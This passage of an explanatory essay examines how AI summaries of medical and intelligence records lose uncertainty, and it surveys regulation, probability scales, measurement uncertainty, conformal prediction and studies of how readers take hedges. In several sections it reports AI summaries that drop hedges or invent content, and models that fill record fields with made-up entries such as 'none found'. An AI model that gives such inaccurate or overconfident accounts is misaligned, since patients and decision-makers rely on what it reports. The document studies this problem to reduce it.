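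Doctors may not catch such errors before they sign. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, 5.3% of the graded notes had an error that the doctor considered potentially serious, and doctors left 14.9% of another set of 960 notes unedited. If they were as likely to leave a note with such an error unedited as any other, about 60 of the pilot's 7,545 notes went into patients' records with a potentially serious error and no edits. The total number filed with such errors could be lower, because doctors are probably more likely to edit bad notes, or higher, because they can edit a note and still miss the error.

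The nightly summaries look safer, since doctors rated 88 of the 100 in the sample as having no potential for harm. But the doctors gave feedback on 40% of the summaries they used and only 7% of those they didn't, so the sample may leave out many of the worst.

### Where AI did as well as doctors

Several studies found that AI summaries were about as good as physicians' summaries. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians reviewed both kinds for 100 hospital stays without knowing which was which. They rated the quality of the model's summaries 3.67 out of 5 and the physicians' 3.77, and preferred neither. The model made more errors per summary (2.91 against 1.82), but its errors were no more dangerous on average. The potential for harm was low for both, although higher for the model (0.84 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 7).

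In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) had eight clinicians compare 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital, also without knowing which were AI-generated. The AI summaries scored lower for completeness but higher for conciseness, so the total scores were equal. For a patient, though, conciseness doesn't make up for a missing test result. Both reviewers of a pair trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the AI version in 85.3%.

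AI sometimes did better than clinicians. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a study in which AI summaries were as good as experts' in 45% of cases and better in 36%. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* (2025), AI summaries needed less editing than physicians' but contained more invented content. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, AI notes averaged 37.1 points out of 40 and clinicians' notes 34.6, but the comparison included only 18 pairs.

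The scale in that last study defines a comprehensible note as one "without ambiguity". That is a reasonable standard for prose, but a grader could easily take points off for "pneumonia vs heart failure", where the wording is ambiguous because the diagnosis is uncertain. A note that leaves out that uncertainty might score higher.

Human notes set a low standard in some respects. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that such notes contain at least one error and four omissions on average. Clinicians writing notes from the same kind of transcripts added slightly more unsupported content than the model but left out less. None of these comparisons counted how many hedges the humans dropped, so we can't tell from them whether AI removes more expressions of uncertainty than a tired doctor does.

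### What the FDA expects software to show

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which tools for supporting medical decisions fall outside device regulation. The FDA issued this version on 6 January 2026 to replace one from 2022, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley.

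A 2016 law exempts software that meets four conditions. Cooley gives the first and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* the other three:

1. It isn't meant to acquire, process or analyse medical images or certain signals.
2. It is meant to display, analyse or print medical information.
3. It is meant to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
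4. It is meant to let the professional review the basis for those recommendations independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

The fourth condition comes closest to requiring software to show uncertainty. According to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, the FDA expects the software to give relevant patient information and show what is known and unknown. Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) mentions the inputs used, the clinical reasoning and links to evidence as suitable context. A tool that recommended continuing apixaban should therefore show that the first scan was blurred and the second report was pending.

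Software for time-critical decisions may fail the fourth condition because the doctor has no time to review anything, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA hasn't clarified what "time critical" means. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* explains that the FDA says it will generally not enforce the device rules against a tool that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation and meets the other conditions. A tool can therefore give one answer without listing alternatives, as long as the doctor can see what the answer is based on.

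This scheme doesn't fit record summaries well. "History of pulmonary embolism" isn't a recommendation, so it isn't clear that software has to show the doubt behind it, even though it could influence a surgeon as much as a recommendation would. The 2016 law has a separate exemption for electronic patient records, but that exemption doesn't cover software meant to interpret or analyse them for diagnosis or treatment.

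There is therefore a good case that a tool that only shortens notes falls outside device regulation, while one that adds "continue apixaban" would have to meet the four conditions to be exempt. The status of a tool that chooses which diagnoses to list depends largely on what its maker says it is for. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance doesn't specifically mention artificial intelligence. A hospital that wants its summaries to preserve uncertainty will probably have to ask for that itself.

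### What a hospital can ask for

A summary can link each claim to the note it came from. This makes checking easier, but checking 12 claims at 20 seconds each would still take four minutes. Kahl and colleagues cite an average of just over five minutes for reviewing a whole chart, so checking every claim would use up most of the time saved. Doctors will probably open only a few links, and the most useful ones are for claims that would change treatment.

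The link also has to lead to the original evidence. If "History of pulmonary embolism" links to the discharge summary, the surgeon finds another confident sentence. A link to the two CT reports would show the mistake. Links can't help with a fact that the summary leaves out, because they are attached only to what it includes.

A hospital can also require the model to copy hedges word for word. An ordinary program can then check that the quoted words appear in the note, which is much easier than judging whether a paraphrase is equally cautious. But an exact quotation can be out of date. A "?PE" (possible pulmonary embolism) written on Monday may have been ruled out by Thursday, so the quotation needs a date and the software has to look for later results. Patients would also need an explanation of what "cannot exclude" means.

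A looser alternative is to label each problem. One of Asgari and colleagues' templates asked GPT-4 to mark every problem as active, suspected, confirmed, past or unknown. It produced 10 major omissions in 25 notes, compared with 24 omissions for an earlier template. But the researchers also changed several other instructions and didn't report how often the labels were right.

The hospital can also keep earlier AI summaries out of the input, as Mehri and colleagues did when they withheld any existing summary of the hospital stay. To do this routinely, the hospital would have to mark which text a model wrote. It would also lose any corrections a doctor had made to the old summary, unless the software kept those separately.

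Conflicts and pending results are easier to notice in lists of their own than in a paragraph. *EHRSummarizer* (2026), a design for record summaries that its developers haven't yet tested, proposes checking whether a summary reports missing data. Conflicts are hard to list well because old copied notes disagree with newer ones all the time, and doctors would soon ignore a list full of stale disagreements. Pending results are much simpler to list because the ordering system already records which tests have no result, so the hospital doesn't need a language model to find them. For the woman with the suspected clot, the list would have had one line, "Repeat CT, report pending", and her own doctor could have looked up the report and stopped the apixaban that week.

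## Recording uncertainty so that it survives each handover

The surgeon who read "History of pulmonary embolism" couldn't tell that a scan report had still been pending when the model wrote the discharge summary. A hospital or an intelligence agency can prevent this kind of loss by attaching a record to each important claim, with separate fields for details such as how likely the claim is, where it came from and what counts against it. The record stays with the text at each handover, so later readers can still find a doubt that a summary leaves out.

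### One claim and its record

Suppose the coast guard is interested in a freighter called the Halden, which has come from a port that arms smugglers often use. (The ship and everything about it are invented.) A dockworker told a liaison officer in Portuguese that he thought the crew had loaded "canos". The word can mean pipes or gun barrels, and a translation program chose gun barrels. An analyst's record might look like this:

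| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The Halden is carrying gun barrels |
| Source's own words | "Acho que eram canos. Estava escuro." (I think they were canos. It was dark.) |
| Likelihood | 42%. Colleagues' estimates ran from 25% to 60% |
| Analytic confidence | Low: one witness, at night, with no earlier reports to judge him by |
| Origin | Dockworker D-17, through the port liaison officer, report 4471 |
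| Dates | Seen 3 May, reported 5 May |
| Shared sources | A partner agency's report 88 also comes from D-17 |
| Contrary evidence | The cargo manifest lists irrigation pipe |
| What the AI step changed | Translated "canos" as "gun barrels". In ten runs it chose "gun barrels" seven times and "pipes" three times |

The last two fields are much more informative together than separately. A manifest that lists pipe is weak evidence by itself that the cargo is pipe, because a smuggler would be unlikely to list guns. It becomes stronger evidence once the reader knows that the dockworker may have said "pipes".

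The record then goes through the chain:

| Step | What the step adds to the record | What the next reader would miss without the record |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Score 0.81, cut-off 0.50, based on the English text only | The high score depends on the translation |
| Fusion | Reports 4471 and 88 counted as one source, likelihood still 42% | The two reports share a witness |
| Summary | A list of the fields it left out, and a link to the full record | Everything the summary omits |

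If the fusion program didn't know about the shared witness, it would count his account twice. Supposing the account multiplies the odds of gun barrels by four, that mistake would raise the probability from 42% to 74%. A language model might then write "Two sources report that the Halden is carrying gun barrels." With the record, the summary could be:

"There is about a 40% chance that the Halden is carrying gun barrels. Confidence is low because the only witness used a word that can also mean pipes, and the manifest lists irrigation pipe."

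This works only if no step overwrites an earlier entry. If new evidence raises the likelihood to 50%, the record should keep the earlier 42% beside it, with the date of the change and the name of the step that made it. Ordinary software should copy the fields, because a language model might rewrite "low: one witness, at night" as "moderate: eyewitness account".

### What intelligence agencies already have to record

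US intelligence agencies already have to keep much of this information. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets their common rules, and its *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* requires endnotes that give each source's originator, date and identifier. Analysts should cite the most original usable version of the information. They must indicate and explain any substantial change they make to the description of an intelligence source's quality. The rules strongly encourage, but don't require, a statement of which sources agree or conflict.

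The rules are weakest in the situations where the coast guard would most need them. In a crisis, an agency may send out a report without its sourcing and reissue it with the sourcing up to 30 days later, by which time the Halden could have unloaded anywhere. An agency may also change or remove the sourcing when it makes a less secret copy of a report, so the officers who act on that copy may not learn where the claim came from.

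A newer directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires agencies to keep AI outputs traceable to their inputs as far as practicable. Agencies must also tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the data, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. But most of the directive doesn't apply to free public tools that an agency uses unmodified. A watermark on the Halden report would also be of limited help, because it wouldn't show that the AI had chosen between pipes and gun barrels.

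An ODNI standard from December 2024 comes closer, covering how analysts should cite classification models and generative AI, according to Federal News Network. Pangea Research, which quotes parts of the standard, says a citation needs enough detail for readers to judge what the tool contributed, which can include the model's version and prompt. When a data provider isn't the original source, the citation should include any changes made to the original data. But the standard concerns public and commercial information, so it may not cover a chatbot's use of intercepted signals in the Chinese ship case.

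Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA, 2025) tells analysts to keep a fully referenced version of each product for audit, with notes on contradictory information that affects a judgment, and to record the competing hypotheses they evaluated. An auditor could later use these records to find uncertainty that the short version left out, but the official making the decision may receive only the short version.

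### Likelihood in words

Intelligence reports usually state likelihood in words. In March 1951, a US estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent recalls asking the other members of the board that had worked on the estimate what odds they had in mind. They had agreed on the wording, but their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

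Kent and a colleague first matched eleven phrases to odds, but decided that the evidence could rarely support such fine distinctions and settled on five. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned phrases such as "serious possibility". Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", thought this gave language a bogus precision. He never got the whole community to accept the table, but both the US and Britain now have official scales:

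| US directive | UK yardstick | Kent's table |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to 5% | Almost certainly not: 2–12% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Probably not: 20–40% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40–50% | Chances about even: 40–60% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% | Probable: 63–87% |
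| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95–100% | Almost certain: 87–99% |

The US scale comes from Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which is still current. Its later amendments deal with training and the office that handles complaints about analysis. As of July 2026, a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists still gave the directive's date as January 2015. The UK scale began at Defence Intelligence in the early 2000s, and the ranges above are from PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

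The 42% probability for the Halden is "unlikely" on the US scale, a "realistic possibility" on the UK scale and "chances about even" in Kent's table. Two analysts with the same belief could therefore appear to disagree. The same word can also mean different probabilities. An American who writes "likely" may mean 78%, but a British reader using the UK scale will take it to mean 75% at most. A record that uses one of these terms should therefore also name the scale and preferably give the probability as a number.

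The US directive also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. This probably helps human readers, but a language model can easily drop a separate sentence such as "We have low confidence in this judgment." A record can store the confidence level and the likelihood in separate fields that software always copies together.

Intelligence agencies have had trouble with confidence levels for decades. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency piloted a system that used percentages for likelihood and letters for confidence in the sources, then discontinued it. A National Intelligence University paper, completed in 2019 and released in 2024, found that agencies still used different criteria for "high", "moderate" and "low" confidence, and that most products seemed to default to "moderate". The paper also argued that likelihood and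 confidence can't be fully separated. For example, it described predicting that a country will "almost certainly" invade and then expressing low confidence as nonsensical, presumably because weak evidence can't justify such an extreme probability, whereas it makes sense to have low confidence in a 42% chance.

PHIA's method avoids some of this by requiring more than a label. Analysts base their confidence rating on the information they had, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They then explain what uncertainty remains and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. For the Halden, they could suggest asking the dockworker what he meant by "canos", which would help the officer more than a rating of "low" alone.

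### Measurements with their uncertainty

Engineers follow a stricter custom. The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, which international measurement bodies first published in 1993, treats a measured value as incomplete without its uncertainty.

Suppose a satellite image shows nine long objects on the quay beside the Halden. An analyst measures one as 7.2 metres. Repeated measurements of it scatter with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and the satellite's documentation gives a standard uncertainty of 0.4 metres for the scale of the image. The guide accepts both kinds of evidence, statistics from repeated readings and other knowledge such as a calibration certificate. If the errors are independent, the combined standard uncertainty is

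u = √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 m

The analyst then multiplies u by a coverage factor, k, and reports the measured length plus or minus the result. With k = 2, this interval contains the true length about 95% of the time if the errors are roughly normal. The complete result is 7.2 m ± 1.0 m (k = 2), which fits both 8-metre gun barrels and 6.5-metre pipes. A program that received only "7.2 m" might rule out both.

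According to the guide, uncertainties should also be transferable, so that someone can use the uncertainty of one result directly in calculating another. The record should therefore list the 0.3 metres from scatter and the 0.4 metres from the image's scale separately. Suppose all nine objects are the same length and a program averages their measurements. Averaging reduces the scatter to 0.1 metres but not the scale error, which is the same for every object, so the standard uncertainty falls only to 0.41 metres. If the program received nine results of "±0.5" and treated their errors as independent, it would calculate 0.17 metres, which would wrongly rule out 8-metre barrels as too long.

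None of this accounts for blunders. If the analyst measured the cargo of the ship in the next berth by mistake, the conclusion could be wrong even if the length was accurate.

### Sets of possible answers

A classifier can also pass on every answer that remains plausible instead of only its favourite. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and other computer scientists began developing in the 1990s, is a way to choose such a set with a guaranteed success rate. The most common version needs n calibration examples with known answers, which the engineers didn't use to train the classifier:

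1. For each calibration example, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct answer. A high score means the classifier did badly.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate α, such as 10%.
3. Sort the scores and let q be the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new case, keep every answer for which 1 minus the classifier's probability is no more than q.

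With 99 calibration images and α at 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.80, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.20. If the classifier then gives the objects on the quay a 46% chance of being pipes, 31% gun barrels and 15% timber, the program records "pipes or gun barrels", whereas a program that passed on only the top answer would have recorded "pipes".

The guarantee is

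P(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α

This holds even if the classifier is poor, although a poor classifier will produce large sets. It requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to come in any order. The new case's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

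Coverage can fall below 90% if the calibration examples are not independent. Suppose the 99 images are 33 near-identical pictures of each of three ships. The 90th smallest score is then the worst of the three ships' scores. A fourth ship has a one in four chance of scoring worse than that, so the real coverage is 75%.

It also fails when conditions change. When the Air Force moved its target-recognition program to a sensor with a different angle, any q calculated from the old images could have been far too low. Engineers can recalibrate on recent examples, or give more weight to old examples that resemble the new conditions, but only if they know the conditions have changed.

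Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over all cases. If one image in ten was taken at night, the sets could be right for 93% of daytime images and 63% of night images and still reach 90% overall. The guarantee also doesn't carry over to the cases a filter selects. If the sets are right for 900 of 1,000 images and the filter passes on 50, most of those 50 could be among the 100 failures. And if a fusion program keeps only the answers that appear in both of two 90% sets, the guarantee drops to 80%.

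The formats suit different parts of the record:

| Format | Entry for the Halden | What a later step can do with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | "Unlikely" (US scale) | Put it in a sentence | Covers everything from 20% to 45% |
| Probability | 42% | Compare it with a threshold or update it | Looks more exact than it is |
| Measurement | 7.2 m ± 1.0 m (k = 2) | Use it in another calculation | Leaves out blunders |
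| Set | Pipes or gun barrels (90% coverage) | Look for evidence that separates them | Coverage can fail without any sign |

### Getting a language model's own uncertainty

The entry "seven times and three times" in the Halden record came from repeated sampling, which means giving a model the same task several times and counting how often the answers agree. Other ways to gauge a model's uncertainty are to ask it for a percentage or to read its hedges.

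*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on three sets of factual questions. The table gives its results for gpt-5-mini. The first three numeric columns show the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, in percentage points. The last three show the AUC, which here is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

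| Method | Gap, SimpleQA | Gap, NQ-Open | Gap, PopQA | AUC, SimpleQA | AUC, NQ-Open | AUC, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges, no instruction | 48 | 25 | 29 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Hedges, told to hedge when unsure | 34 | 21 | 23 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Stated percentage | 29 | 32 | 33 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Repeated sampling | 26 | 13 | 11 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

Repeated sampling had the best calibration on all three sets, but the stated percentages separated right answers from wrong ones about as well or better. An office that can't run each question ten times could therefore ask for a percentage and correct it using questions with known answers. This correction could do little for the uninstructed hedges on NQ-Open, which separated right answers from wrong ones hardly better than chance.

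Sampling did worst on SimpleQA, the hardest set, where gpt-5-mini gets only about 20% of answers right. Agreement between runs measures consistency, and a model can give the same wrong answer ten times.

Researchers can also train a model to hedge in line with its own consistency. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions. They estimated the model's confidence in each answer from how many of the other samples didn't contradict it, then added a matching hedge, such as "likely" for 55% to 70%. Finally, they trained the model on its own hedged answers. They scored how well hedges matched confidence on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no relationship:

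| Model | Untrained | Untrained, told to express uncertainty | Trained to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The largest of these models did nearly as well on two other question sets (0.76 and 0.77), and training lowered its accuracy by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. The improvement is large for about 18 hours of computing, mostly to generate the training data. But all three models are small, and the questions had short factual answers.

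Without such training, hedges may not have a consistent meaning even when the same model uses them. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average consistency when it used that hedge, then checked how well this average predicted its consistency on new questions. On questions from the same dataset, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. On other datasets it was between 0.12 and 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. So an office that had worked out what "probably" means when a model answers medical questions couldn't safely apply that figure to shipping reports. Recording the consistency itself, such as "7 of 10 runs", avoids this problem.

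All of these methods measure processing uncertainty, and none of them preserves the source's doubt. Suppose someone asks a model ten times what the dockworker reported, and it answers "gun barrels" every time. The model is completely consistent, but the dockworker was unsure and it was dark. If software copied that 100% into the likelihood field, the record would create false certainty. The record therefore needs separate fields for the model's consistency and the witness's "I think", and an analyst has to consider both when estimating the likelihood. The studies also tested answers to questions, not summaries of evidence, so they don't show how often a model trained to express its own uncertainty would preserve someone else's.

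### False precision, unread records and invented entries

Writing 42% suggests that the analyst could tell it from 41%, which nobody could with one witness in the dark. PHIA says it uses words to avoid this false precision, since most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data. The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit instead advises attaching numbers where possible, unless readers already know an established scale, and rounding them to suit the uncertainty. Both positions are reasonable, but they apply mainly to what people see. Rounding inside the record would lose information at every step, so software can keep 42% for calculations and show the officer "about 40%", as in the summary above.

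Length is a harder problem, because an officer with twenty ships to consider won't read nine fields for each. The toolkit warns that a long list of caveats is unhelpful and recommends starting with the two or three that most affect the decision. For the Halden, the double meaning of "canos" clearly belongs among them, because the likelihood might fall to 5% if the dockworker says he meant pipes, or rise above the officer's threshold of 90% if he says he meant guns. The date of his report would hardly change anything. The other fields are still useful even if the officer doesn't read them, because the fusion program needs the shared source and an investigator may need the origin.

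Somebody also has to fill in these fields. If a record takes ten minutes, the intelligence office that gets 585 flagged reports a week would need almost 98 hours to record them all. It could keep full records only for the 85 highest-scoring reports, which would take about 14 hours, and add others when a decision depends on them. Or it could have a language model fill in the fields.

The second option is risky. A model that must complete a field called "contrary evidence" may write "none found" without having had access to the manifest, and one that must choose a confidence level may pick "moderate" as often as people do. The record would look more thorough than a plain paragraph, so an invented entry could mislead readers more, much as the standard format did in the Chinese ship case.

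Software can fill in the origin, dates and original wording from the files without a language model. If a model suggests an entry, the record should label it as model-generated and include a quotation that a program can look up in the source. The form should also accept "unknown" and distinguish "none found in the manifest and port register" from "nobody has looked". Before relying on a model to suggest entries, the office could test it on files that contain a known contradiction and count how often it leaves the contradiction out.

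## Presenting uncertainty to the person who decides

Preserving every doubt in a record does no good if the reader skips or misunderstands them. Researchers have tested whether showing people uncertainty improves their decisions, with conflicting results. In some experiments a hedge made people more accurate, but in others people understood the hedge and decided no better, or took it to mean something quite different from what the writer intended.

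### What readers take from a confident answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States and used three models that are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o). Each person saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Readers never saw these probabilities.

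When the models explained their answers in their usual way, readers tended to overrate the answers and had trouble telling right ones from wrong ones. Between a right answer and a wrong one, the model's confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' confidence was higher for the right one only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

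In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", regardless of their actual confidence. Readers' confidence followed these words closely. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and more accurately separated right answers from wrong ones.

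But matching the hedges to the model's confidence didn't make readers' choices more accurate in the multiple-choice part, where they also had to choose an answer themselves. Steyvers and colleagues think this is because the readers knew too little about the subjects. Readers chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

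The hedges also had little chance of improving answers on this task. Suppose a model gives answer A a 40% chance and B, C and D 20% each. A reader who knows nothing about the subject should still choose A, however well the model expresses its doubt. Knowing the model's doubt is useful if the reader can decline to answer, just as the coast guard officer could leave a doubtful ship alone. A doctor who can order another scan has a similar option, so this result is little evidence of how hedges would affect her decisions.

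Small differences in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer, depending on the phrase that introduced it:

| Opening phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. Part of the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" may therefore be chance. The 4% is harder to attribute to chance. If answers that begin with "I'm not sure" are right 40% of the time, readers who reject nearly all of them are discarding some useful evidence.

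### Hedges placed at random

In 2023, soon after search engines added chatbots, Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people couldn't answer from memory (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024). Everyone could search the internet, and three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. For two of those three groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

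| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% |
| No AI | 74.2% |

Only first-person hedges produced a statistically significant improvement over no hedges. People did about as well with no AI as with the hedged AI, which isn't surprising when the AI is wrong half the time.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge revealed nothing about whether an answer was wrong. It probably helped because it made people more careful with a system that deserved suspicion. The next table shows how often people answered correctly, depending on whether the AI was right and whether it hedged:

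| Type of hedge | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

A first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects held, random hedging would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time (8.4 / 11.4). For impersonal hedges, the threshold would be about 57%. These figures are rough because the analysis was exploratory, and people might react differently to a better system. But the experiment doesn't justify a hospital adding "I'm not sure" to the output of a tool that is right 95% of the time.

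The hedges may also have made people doubt answers without hedges. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. The impersonal group showed no such effect. People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again, rating their willingness at 2.91 out of 5 instead of 3.25. A company that wants people to keep using its product therefore has a reason to leave the hedges out.

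Kim and colleagues also asked the 186 people who had seen hedges why the AI expressed doubt. Most (102) thought it had been unable to answer the question properly, for instance because it found conflicting information. A few thought it was hedging to avoid liability, and people who read a hedge that way have little reason to check the answer.

### Probability words and shaded lines

Intelligence agencies try to avoid vague hedges by using official scales of probability words. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, tested how well people understand these words and whether pictures work better. Their 62 participants were Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. Each looked at three charts linking twelve people to an insurgent group and estimated the chance that each person belonged to it. One chart labeled the links with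 English probability words, another showed probability by how dark the lines were, and the third by how thick they were.

All but one of the words came from the UK scale, and "roughly even chance" came from the US one:

| Term | Midpoint of the official range | Median reading |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 2.5% | 30% |
| Highly unlikely | 15% | 10% |
| Unlikely | 30% | 30% |
| Realistic possibility | 45% | 60% |
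| Roughly even chance | 50% | 50% |
| Likely | 65% | 70% |
| Highly likely | 85% | 85% |
| Almost certain | 97.5% | 95% |

Most of the medians are close, but the median for "remote chance" is far off. Individual readings of the phrase ranged from 5% to 65%, and the typical reader took it to mean something more likely than "highly unlikely". Suppose an embassy should evacuate its staff if the chance of an attack is above 20%. An analyst who writes "remote chance" means 5% at most, but a typical reader in this study would have evacuated.

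The participants weren't native English speakers, and native speakers may well understand "remote chance" better. But allies regularly share reports across languages, so the mistake matters in practice. Printing the official ranges may not be enough to correct it. Dhami and colleagues cite research in which people found it hard to replace their own understanding of a word with an official definition.

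The lines conveyed probability no better than the words. When the intended probability rose by 10 points, participants' average estimate rose by 8.0 points for words, 7.7 for darkness and 7.2 for thickness. Only the difference between words and thickness was statistically significant. Four links appeared twice in each chart, and participants gave the same estimate both times for 84% of the words, 63% of the shades and 54% of the thicknesses. About a fifth of participants took a darker line to mean a lower probability.

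The charts had no legend because the researchers wanted to learn which reading came naturally. A legend would fix the direction of the shading and might make readings more consistent. The study shows that people can misread a probability before they begin to weigh it, but it didn't test numbers, the obvious alternative to both formats, or ask anyone to make a decision.

### Sets of possible answers

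The prediction sets from the last section give the reader every answer that remains plausible. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports a trial in which people were able to use such sets effectively. An earlier comparison between sets and single best guesses used hand-picked images, some chosen because the best guess was wrong. That selection favored the sets, since a set can still contain the right answer when the best guess is wrong.

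It is less clear what a person should do with a set. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use one is "underdefined". In the invented case of the freighter Halden, the set was "pipes or gun barrels". An officer could treat the two as equally likely, lean towards guns because the ship came from a smugglers' port, or look more closely because there are two answers. These lead to different decisions, and the set alone doesn't show which is right. If she needs a 90% chance of guns before boarding, she needs a probability, which the set doesn't give.

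The set is more useful if the officer has information the classifier lacks. Plastic irrigation pipe weighs much less than steel gun barrels, so if she can see how low the ship sits in the water, she might be able to tell which it is carrying. A single best guess of "pipes" wouldn't have prompted her to look.

Some researchers have proposed letting experts choose only from the set. This stops an expert from picking an answer that the classifier excluded on good evidence, but it also limits the expert's accuracy. If the sets contain the right answer 90% of the time, an expert restricted to them can be right at most 90% of the time, even one who would be right 95% of the time alone.

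### When the reader has already seen the evidence

A misleading AI summary can distort people's memory of an event they have seen. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) showed participants a video of a car hitting a pedestrian, later had them read an accurate or misleading AI-generated summary, and then tested their memory. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports 84% accuracy after an accurate summary and 45% after a misleading one. Khusainov (2026), writing in Russian for Medical Insider, reports that the effect persisted whether participants thought a human or an AI had written the summary.

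An "AI-generated" label may therefore give little protection against this kind of error. The finding matters particularly for police work because AI systems increasingly write incident reports, as Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*. Reading a faulty draft could change what an officer who was at the scene remembers, so the officer's approval of the report may be a weaker safeguard than it seems.

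The experiment compared accurate summaries with misleading ones that contained false details. It didn't compare hedged summaries with confident ones, so it can't show whether "the car was possibly speeding" would have done less damage than "the car was speeding". Sim and colleagues also had language models summarise videos and found that most of the summaries left out the most central event. That is a serious failure, but the effect on memory that they measured came from misleading information.

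Misleading AI can also make people doubt things they remember correctly. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes a study in which people who had talked with a misleading chatbot were less confident in their accurate memories than people who had talked with an honest one. Similarly, a doctor who has examined a patient might give her own observations too little weight after reading a summary that contradicts them. She could reduce the risk by writing down her findings before she opens the summary.

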